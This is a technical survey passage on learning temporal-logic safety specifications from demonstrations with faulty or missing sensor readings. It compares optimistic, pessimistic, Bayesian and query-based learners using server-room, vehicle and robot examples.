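Suppose that x in the inseparable example is the distance in metres that a vehicle keeps from a pedestrian, and that the specification has the form x > c. The thresholds that fit depend on what the learner requires of each band:

| Positive band [4, 9] | Negative band [1, 6] | Thresholds that fit |
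|---|---|---|
| at least one value fits | at least one value fits | 1 ≤ c < 9 |
| every value fits | every value fits | none |
| at least one value fits | every value fits | 6 ≤ c < 9 |
| every value fits | at least one value fits | 1 ≤ c < 4 |

Optimistic learning leaves so much room that the demonstrations hardly constrain the threshold, while pessimistic learning leaves no room at all. Because optimistic learning allows thresholds from 1 to 9, the fitted model also gives little of the information about plausible values that Hüllermeier hoped to gain from it.

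The same contrast appears with discrete traces. The single proposition that fits every group of trace estimates under the optimistic criterion fails under the pessimistic one, because in every group it is true at step 0 on some traces and false on others.

Fahim and colleagues do not require every estimate to fit, because some estimates belong to both a positive and a negative demonstration and because the requirement would treat uncertain estimates as ground truth. With an error bound of k, two recordings of equal length share an estimate exactly when they differ in at most 2k readings. A pessimistic learner therefore needs every positive recording to differ from every negative one in at least 2k + 1 readings, or three when k = 1. The safe and unsafe cooling traces {hot,Occ}{Occ,AC}{} and {hot,Occ}{Occ}{} differ in only one reading, so they do not meet this requirement.

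Bands are less demanding here because they limit the size of each error instead of the number of errors. One clear difference at one step is enough to separate two bands. But a band can't represent a rare spike at an unknown time unless it covers the sensor's full range at every step.

### Readings known to be missing

A band can represent a missing reading at a known step as an interval covering every value the sensor could have returned. *Online Monitoring of Spatio-Temporal Properties for Imprecise Signals* (2021) points out that a monitor without intervals must fill the gap with an approximate value, whereas intervals give upper and lower bounds that may be enough to decide whether the formula holds.

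Suppose the thermometer covers −20 to 60 °C and the reading at step 1 is missing. F(temperature > 25) still has a worst-case margin of 0.8, because step 0 alone satisfies it. G(temperature < 30) has a worst-case margin of −30, because the room might have been 60 °C at step 1. One gap in one positive demonstration therefore rules out every pessimistic "always" rule about that sensor, unless the rule's threshold lies outside the sensor's range.

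Knowledge of the physical system can narrow the gap. If the room's temperature can't change by more than 3 °C between steps, and the readings on either side are exact, the missing reading lies between 23.3 and 26.9 °C. The margin of G(temperature < 30) is then 3.1.

In a discrete trace, a missing reading has two possible values, so it produces two trace estimates. The server room sample has two positive demonstrations, P1 and P2, in which the cooling never stops, and three negative ones, each with a one-step outage. The true formula is G AC. The table shows the smallest formula that each learner can return if one AC reading is marked as missing and everything else is correct.

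| Missing reading | Optimistic learner | Pessimistic learner |
|---|---|---|
| AC at step 1 of P2, where the cooling was on | G AC | hot ∨ G AC |
| AC at step 1 of N1, where the cooling was off | G AC | none |

In the first row, the pessimistic learner has to accept P2 whether or not the cooling stopped, so it adds the same dangerous exception for hot rooms that an exact learner adds when it treats the lost reading as accurate. In the second row, it has to reject N1 even if the cooling never stopped, but that version of N1 is identical to P1.

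*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* trains an optimistic and a pessimistic predictor together and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. Its data have imprecise labels, but the idea also applies to formulas. For P2, the two learned formulas give different results only on traces where the room starts hot and the cooling later stops, so an engineer would know which situation to record next.

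### Which requirement suits which demonstrations

When missing a hazard is worse than raising a false alarm, the learner should reject every possible version of a negative demonstration, because any of them may be the hazard that occurred. It should accept at least one version of a positive demonstration but need not accept them all, because some may contain a hazard that never happened.

For the vehicle, this combination gives a threshold of at least 6 metres, which excludes every distance that the negative demonstration might have had but may also forbid safe distances between 4 and 6 metres. The opposite combination gives a threshold below 4 metres and may permit a distance already known to be dangerous. In the server room, the safer combination returns G AC when P2 has the gap. When N1 has the gap, no formula fits, and the engineer learns that this recording doesn't show what went wrong.

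Fahim and colleagues' encoding would need only a small change to require every negative estimate to violate the formula, whether or not the solver selects that estimate.

This works only if there are few possible errors and it is known where they can occur. With k = 1 and errors allowed anywhere, the possible traces for a one-step outage include uninterrupted cooling. The learner must then reject uninterrupted cooling, so G AC no longer fits. The formula hot ∧ G AC fits all five demonstrations, but it requires the room to start hot, which no controller can guarantee. More generally, the learner rules out the true formula whenever changing at most k readings turns a recorded hazard into a safe run.

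### What probabilities would add

Optimistic and pessimistic learning both treat likely and unlikely traces alike. If each estimate had a probability, a learner could set two thresholds: a minimum probability that a positive demonstration satisfies the formula, and a minimum probability that a negative demonstration violates it. Optimistic learning accepts any probability above zero, while pessimistic learning requires certainty. An engineer worried about hazards could set a high threshold for negative demonstrations and a lower one for positive demonstrations.

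Researchers already use such probabilities to learn reward machines, which are automata that describe which sequences of events earn a reward. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each proposition is true, given its sensor's output. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) does the same, basing its prior probabilities on how often each proposition occurs in the environment. Two of its sensors have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99, so they are right 99% of the time whether the proposition is true or false.

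Even such a good sensor is unreliable about rare events. If a robot is in a stairwell at 1% of steps, the probability that it is there when the sensor reports "stairwell" is

(0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 0.5.

A report of "no stairwell" is wrong only about once in 10,000 times. Hamming distance counts a correction in either direction as one error. A learner that used these probabilities could dismiss a single stairwell reading in a positive demonstration with only a small penalty and keep the rule G ¬stairs, but it would need strong evidence before assuming that the sensor had missed a visit.

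The calculation assumes that errors in different propositions are independent, which is false when one fault affects several sensors. Missing readings are another problem, because whether a reading is missing may depend on its value. *PYRREGULAR* (2025) gives the example of people who take off a heart monitor when they feel unwell, so that the gaps coincide with spikes in heart rate. A probability based on the recorded values would make a normal heart rate look likely during those gaps, while a full-range band would still include the spike.

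## Safeguards between a learned formula and a controller

Engineers who doubt a learned formula can add handwritten safety rules to it, plan for several candidate formulas at once, or ask an expert about cases where the candidates disagree. Researchers have built and tested each of these safeguards, but not against sensor faults or lost readings.

### Learning under a fixed safety rule

In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe and colleagues learn a task from successful demonstrations and enforce a safety rule that an engineer has written in LTL. The learner returns an automaton instead of a formula. Each transition has a probability that represents the demonstrators' preferences, estimated from how often they took it.

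The learner first arranges the demonstrations in a tree, where traces share a path until they differ. It then merges nodes with similar continuations, which turns a record of particular runs into a general description of the task. A parameter α controls how readily it merges nodes.

Merging nodes can make the learned automaton accept unsafe behaviour that nobody demonstrated. Suppose one cooling demonstration begins {Occ}{} and another begins {hot,Occ}{Occ,AC}. If the learner merges the two nodes reached after the first step, anything that can follow {Occ} can also follow {hot,Occ}. The automaton then accepts {hot,Occ}{}, where the cooling fails to come on.

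To prevent this, the method translates the safety rule into a separate automaton and labels every tree node with the state that this safety automaton reaches on the same path. The learner may merge two nodes only if they have the same safety state. In the example, the first node's state is *idle* and the second's is *due*, because cooling is required next, so the learner cannot merge them. If every path in the original tree obeys the rule, each permitted merge preserves this property, and the finished automaton accepts no trace that breaks the rule.

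The alternative is to merge freely and delete the unsafe transitions afterwards. This also gives a safe automaton, but it distorts the preferences. In one test task, a robot must reach a charging station but may not charge while wet. It can dry off on a carpet or by staying on empty floor for ten steps. Suppose, with invented counts, that the robot went to the carpet all ten times it was wet. Of the 100 times it was dry, it charged 60 times, crossed empty floor 30 times and crossed the carpet ten times. Merging the wet and dry nodes gives totals of 60 for charging, 30 for the floor and 20 for the carpet. Deleting the option to charge while wet leaves only the floor and the carpet, so a wet robot now goes to the carpet with a probability of 40%, although the demonstrators always chose the carpet when the robot was wet.

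Watanabe and colleagues measured this effect with five demonstrations of the charging task. With α = 4, unrestricted merging produced an automaton that only required the robot to reach the station. Deleting unsafe transitions afterwards gave a safe automaton with 13 states and an average error of 0.00165 in its trace probabilities. Enforcing the rule during merging gave a smaller automaton with an error of 0.0000742, about 22 times lower. In further tests with more demonstrations, enforcing the rule during merging was slower but still more accurate. No automaton learned in those tests violated the rule.

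The synthesis step then solves a game between the robot and its environment, as reactive synthesis does for a formula. Because low cost and demonstrated preferences often conflict, it returns several strategies with different trade-offs. In one simulation, an underwater vehicle had to visit a shipwreck and a moving school of fish. One strategy guaranteed an energy cost of at most 40 and a preference cost (the negative logarithm of the trace's probability) of at most 40.72, while another guaranteed at most 59 and 20.01, respectively. The vehicle completed the task within the guaranteed costs in all 1,000 simulated runs with randomly moving fish.

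### When a recording breaks the safety rule

The safety proof for restricted merging assumes that no recorded demonstration violates the rule. A single wrong reading can make a safe run appear to violate it. Suppose the rule is G ¬lava and each reading has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The probability that five safe demonstrations of 15 steps all appear to obey the rule is 0.99⁷⁵, or about 47%, and with a thousand such demonstrations it is practically zero.

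If a recording violates the rule, its path reaches a node for which the safety automaton has no permitted state. Deleting unsafe transitions afterwards still works, because it removes that path along with the other unsafe ones. But if the cooling sensor was stuck at "off", the deletion removes every recording of a hot, occupied room, and there is no data left for synthesizing a strategy for such rooms.

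A violation can also be useful because it reveals an error. If the engineer is certain of the rule and the positive label, the error must be in the recording. For example, {hot,Occ}{Occ}{} is the safe cooling run with its AC reading lost. If at most one reading is wrong, the true trace is one of ten, and only three of those obey the cooling rule. The engineer therefore has three explanations to check: the room was not hot at step 0, it was empty at step 0, or the cooling was on at step 1.

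Errors that don't break the safety rule go undetected. Suppose the underwater vehicle's rule is to avoid coral, and one of a thousand recordings is missing its shipwreck reading. The learned automaton must accept all the demonstrations, so it accepts a mission that skips the shipwreck. A transition taken once in a thousand times adds only −ln 0.001, or about 6.9, to the preference cost. The two strategies above differ by more than 20 in preference cost, so synthesis could offer the shortened mission as a low-cost but less preferred way to complete the task.

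### Bayesian inference of specifications

A learner can also keep several formulas and attach a probability to each. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, do this for formulas built by joining three kinds of parts with "and":

- G τ, a condition that must always hold, such as keeping away from a threat
- π → F ω, a subtask ω that must eventually be completed if the condition π holds at the start
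- π → (¬ω₂ U ω₁), an ordering in which subtask ω₂ must wait for ω₁

The probability of a formula φ given the demonstrations follows from Bayes' rule:

P(φ | demonstrations) ∝ P(φ) × Π over all demonstrations of P(demonstration | φ)

The first factor is the prior, which comes from a random procedure for generating formulas, and the remaining factors are likelihoods. If each of a formula's n parts were true or false at random, all of them would hold in one case out of 2ⁿ. A demonstration that satisfies the formula therefore gets a likelihood proportional to 2ⁿ, and one that violates it gets a small value based on a constant ε. Each extra part doubles the likelihood of each demonstration that still satisfies the formula, so the learner can work from positive demonstrations alone without settling on the trivial formula "true".

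Shah and colleagues chose ε so that one violating demonstration cancels the evidence from four satisfying ones, so the evidence favors a rule as long as fewer than about one demonstration in five appears to break it. If 1% of readings are wrong, about 14% of safe 15-step traces appear to break a rule of the form G ¬p, and the learner would probably keep the rule. With 50-step traces, the share rises to 39%, and the learner would probably drop it.

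Because of the same tolerance, a learned formula can require something that demonstrators did only out of habit. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, recorded 71 demonstrations of people setting a dinner table. With one of the priors, the most probable formula required the fork to be placed before the spoon. The task did not require this order, and four demonstrations reversed it. Those four offset only 16 of the 67 that put the fork first, so the evidence still favours the extra rule.

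The 2019 version also accepts negative demonstrations. In a test with 24 simulated air-combat exercises, an expert judged whether each mission objective had been met. For the objective of losing no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft, the learned formula also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons, which was not part of the objective but often happened in exercises that met it.

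### Does the likelihood account for wrong readings?

The likelihood accounts for ambiguous demonstrations and occasional disagreements, but not for sensor errors. The method assumes a known function that converts the system's state into propositions, and it evaluates each formula on the resulting trace as if every reading were correct. The constant ε applies to a whole demonstration, so under G AC, a 15-step trace with one missing cooling reading is penalised as much as one in which the cooling never ran.

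A likelihood for sensor errors would distinguish one recorded outage from the loss of all 15 readings. If 1% of readings are wrong, the probability of recording one specific outage during uninterrupted cooling is about 0.9%, while the probability of losing all 15 readings is 10⁻³⁰. The likelihood would sum such probabilities over all the traces that might have happened, weighting each trace by its probability under the formula.

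*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* already models single readings this way, using each sensor's error rates. Shah and colleagues' learner would need sensor error rates as well as ε.

The choice of formula parts also limits what can be learned. None of the three can express "whenever the room is hot and occupied, the cooling is on at the next step" unless someone defines that whole condition as a proposition in advance. Without that proposition, the true cooling requirement would start with a probability of zero, and no number of demonstrations could raise it.

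### Planning for several formulas at once

A planner needs a rule for what to do when the formulas conflict. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2020) defines four criteria, each of which assigns a reward to a finished trace.

Suppose that after the lost reading in the server room, a learner assigns 75% probability to hot ∨ G AC and 25% to the true formula, G AC. The table compares two traces that start hot, one in which the cooling never stops and one in which it never runs.

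| Criterion | Reward | Cooling never stops | Cooling never runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 if the most probable formula holds, otherwise −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum coverage | number of formulas that hold minus number that fail | 2 | 0 |
| Minimum regret | the same difference, with each formula weighted by its probability | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | as minimum regret, but using only the most probable formulas that together reach 1 − δ | 0.75 | 0.75 |

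Under maximum coverage and minimum regret, the planner keeps the cooling on even though the more probable formula has a dangerous exception. G AC is stricter, so satisfying it satisfies both formulas. The other two criteria leave out G AC and give both traces the same reward. With δ at 0.2, the chance-constrained planner would include G AC and would also keep the cooling on.

Shah and colleagues tested three of the criteria on the dinner-table task, using formulas learned from 30 demonstrations. The learner kept 25 formulas, and the true one was the fourth most probable. The true formula allows 6,720 orders for placing the eight objects. They trained a planner for each setting and ran each one 20,000 times in simulation and 20 times on a robot arm.

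| Criterion | Formulas used | Violations in simulation | Violations on the robot | Different orders in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3 | 0 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 13 | 0 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 10,080 | 8 | 10,215 |

The most probable formula lacked an ordering rule that the true one contains, so using it alone led to violations in about half of the simulated runs. With δ = 0.3, the planner used only the top three formulas, none of which was the true one, yet it violated the true requirement only 13 times. Presumably the three formulas together contained the ordering rules that mattered. Planning for several formulas can therefore help even if none of them is exactly right, as long as each necessary rule appears in at least one formula with enough weight. The planners did, however,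 use fewer of the valid orders.

This protection fails when a fault affects the whole sample. If the cooling sensor is stuck at "off" in every recording, G AC is false in all of them and its probability falls towards zero. The planner then optimises for formulas that are all wrong in the same way. The formulas can also be incompatible. For example, no controller can satisfy both the true cooling requirement and G(AC → Occ), which the Hamming-distance method often returned. Minimum regret would favour the more probable one.

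Even without sensor errors, a learner can be confident in an incorrect formula. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020) found in simulations that learning from demonstrations alone often gave high probabilities to formulas that didn't match the true one. They suggest that repeated, similar demonstrations made overly strict formulas look certain.

### Asking an expert where the formulas disagree

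Their remedy was to let the robot ask the teacher to judge a run. The robot uses its current belief to compute the probability that a possible run is acceptable, and it performs the run whose probability is closest to 50%. In a user study, 27 people each taught a robot to set a table with two demonstrations and three such questions. The robot made no mistakes in its final test runs. The most probable formula was the true one for 14 of the 21 people who taught the first task and for two of the six who taught the second. The method assumes that the teacher's judgements are always correct.

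Roy and Huang's learner gets its information mainly from these questions. It lists every formula up to a given size that agrees with the labels so far and takes the smallest as its hypothesis. It then picks another formula from the list and searches for a short trace that satisfies only one of the two. A person labels that trace, and the learner discards every formula that disagrees with the label. If no such trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the learner discards the second one without requesting a label.

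In the server room example, the one-step trace {hot} satisfies hot ∨ G AC but violates G AC. To choose between the formulas, the expert only has to decide whether the cooling may be off when the room is hot. This is much easier than reviewing a formula, a task people often get wrong.

Each run on the 36 targets started with ten labelled traces. When the learner compared its hypothesis with every rival, it found a formula equivalent to the target in all 180 runs. It needed 6.2 more labels on average when traces could contain any sequence of events, and 2.5 when they had to be possible in a simulated environment. When it compared its hypothesis with only the three highest-ranked rivals, it sometimes stopped too early, succeeding in 64 to 100 of the 100 unrestricted runs and 40 to 64 of the 80 environment runs, depending on how it ranked the rivals. A program that knew the target supplied all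 the labels, and the search's size limit was only one above the target's size.

Generated traces contain no sensor errors because no sensor recorded them, but the starting sample may contain some. Suppose it includes {hot,AC}{}{AC}, the server-room recording with the lost cooling reading, labelled positive because the real run was safe. G AC is false on this trace, so the learner discards that formula before asking the first question. If the expert then rejects {hot}, the learner also discards hot ∨ G AC and tries another formula with an exception, such as AC ∧ (hot ∨ G AC), which lets the cooling stop after the first step if the room started hot.

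More queries can't reveal the mistake, because all the remaining formulas accept the corrupted recording and so the learner never queries it. Each answer also eliminates only one of the two formulas being compared, so at least one candidate always remains and the search ends normally with a wrong formula.

The expert could prevent this by labelling the recording as written instead of judging the run that produced it. The trace {hot,AC}{}{AC} shows a server room without cooling at step 1, so the expert would reject it, and G AC would remain a candidate. A sensor error would then change only which trace the expert sees. The drawbacks are that the recording would no longer count as evidence of what the real system did, and someone would have to judge every recording again.

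The expert can still make mistakes. Any wrong label eliminates the true formula, because the learner keeps only formulas that agree with all the labels. If an expert gets 5% of labels wrong, the probability of at least one mistake in 16 labels is about 56%. Roy and Huang leave noisy labels and tests with real users to future work. A Bayesian learner would handle mistakes better, because a wrong label would lower the true formula's probability without reducing it to zero.

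### Combining the safeguards

An engineer could first check every positive recording against the hand-written safety rules. Any recording that breaks a rule needs repair or a new label. A learner that models sensor errors could then assign probabilities to the candidate formulas, and an expert could label traces that the most probable formulas classify differently.

Safety rules can also reduce the number of labels the learner needs from the teacher. Roy and Huang let the teacher supply a partial requirement, and the learner first searches the formulas that are at least as strict on short traces. A hand-written safety rule could be used as the partial requirement. In their tests with unrestricted traces, correct partial requirements reduced the average number of labels from 16.0 to 14.1. Incorrect ones reduced the success rate from 100% to 58%, so the harm from a mistaken rule could outweigh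 the effort saved by a correct one.

The planner should treat the safety rules as fixed constraints and apply minimum regret only to what remains uncertain. If the rules were ordinary formulas in the belief, the planner could break a rule to satisfy a more probable formula. If no controller satisfies the rules together with the leading candidates, the engineer can also ask the expert about that conflict.

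The hand-written rule still has to describe the hazard correctly. In an example from Watanabe and colleagues, a robot mixing a cocktail must not pour the third ingredient before the first two. They write this rule as G(o₂ → X(¬o₀ ∧ ¬o₁)), where o₀, o₁ and o₂ stand for the three ingredients in order. The formula forbids the first two ingredients only at the step right after the third. If the robot pours nothing during that step, it may then add the first two, which is the wrong order. Replacing X with G would forbid this. The robot in the experiment kept the right order, but the formula alone did not guarantee it.

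The rule must also require action where inaction is dangerous. The formula G ¬stairs keeps a robot out of a stairwell, and the robot can satisfy it safely by staying parked. But a rule meant to protect people from heat must require cooling.

Finally, the rule depends on the sensors the controller uses after deployment. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* explains that when perception is noisy and the noise is modelled as random, the guarantees have to be probabilistic. Some planners therefore work with a probability distribution over the robot's possible states, and some specifications set requirements on that distribution. For the stairwell, such a rule could limit the probability that the robot is inside it.

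These methods need a realistic model of the sensor. If the thermometer sticks at a low value and the model doesn't allow for this, the controller never registers a hot room. It can then leave the cooling off and still satisfy G((hot ∧ Occ) → X AC) on every recorded trace. Detecting the stuck thermometer requires a second thermometer or some other check on the sensor.
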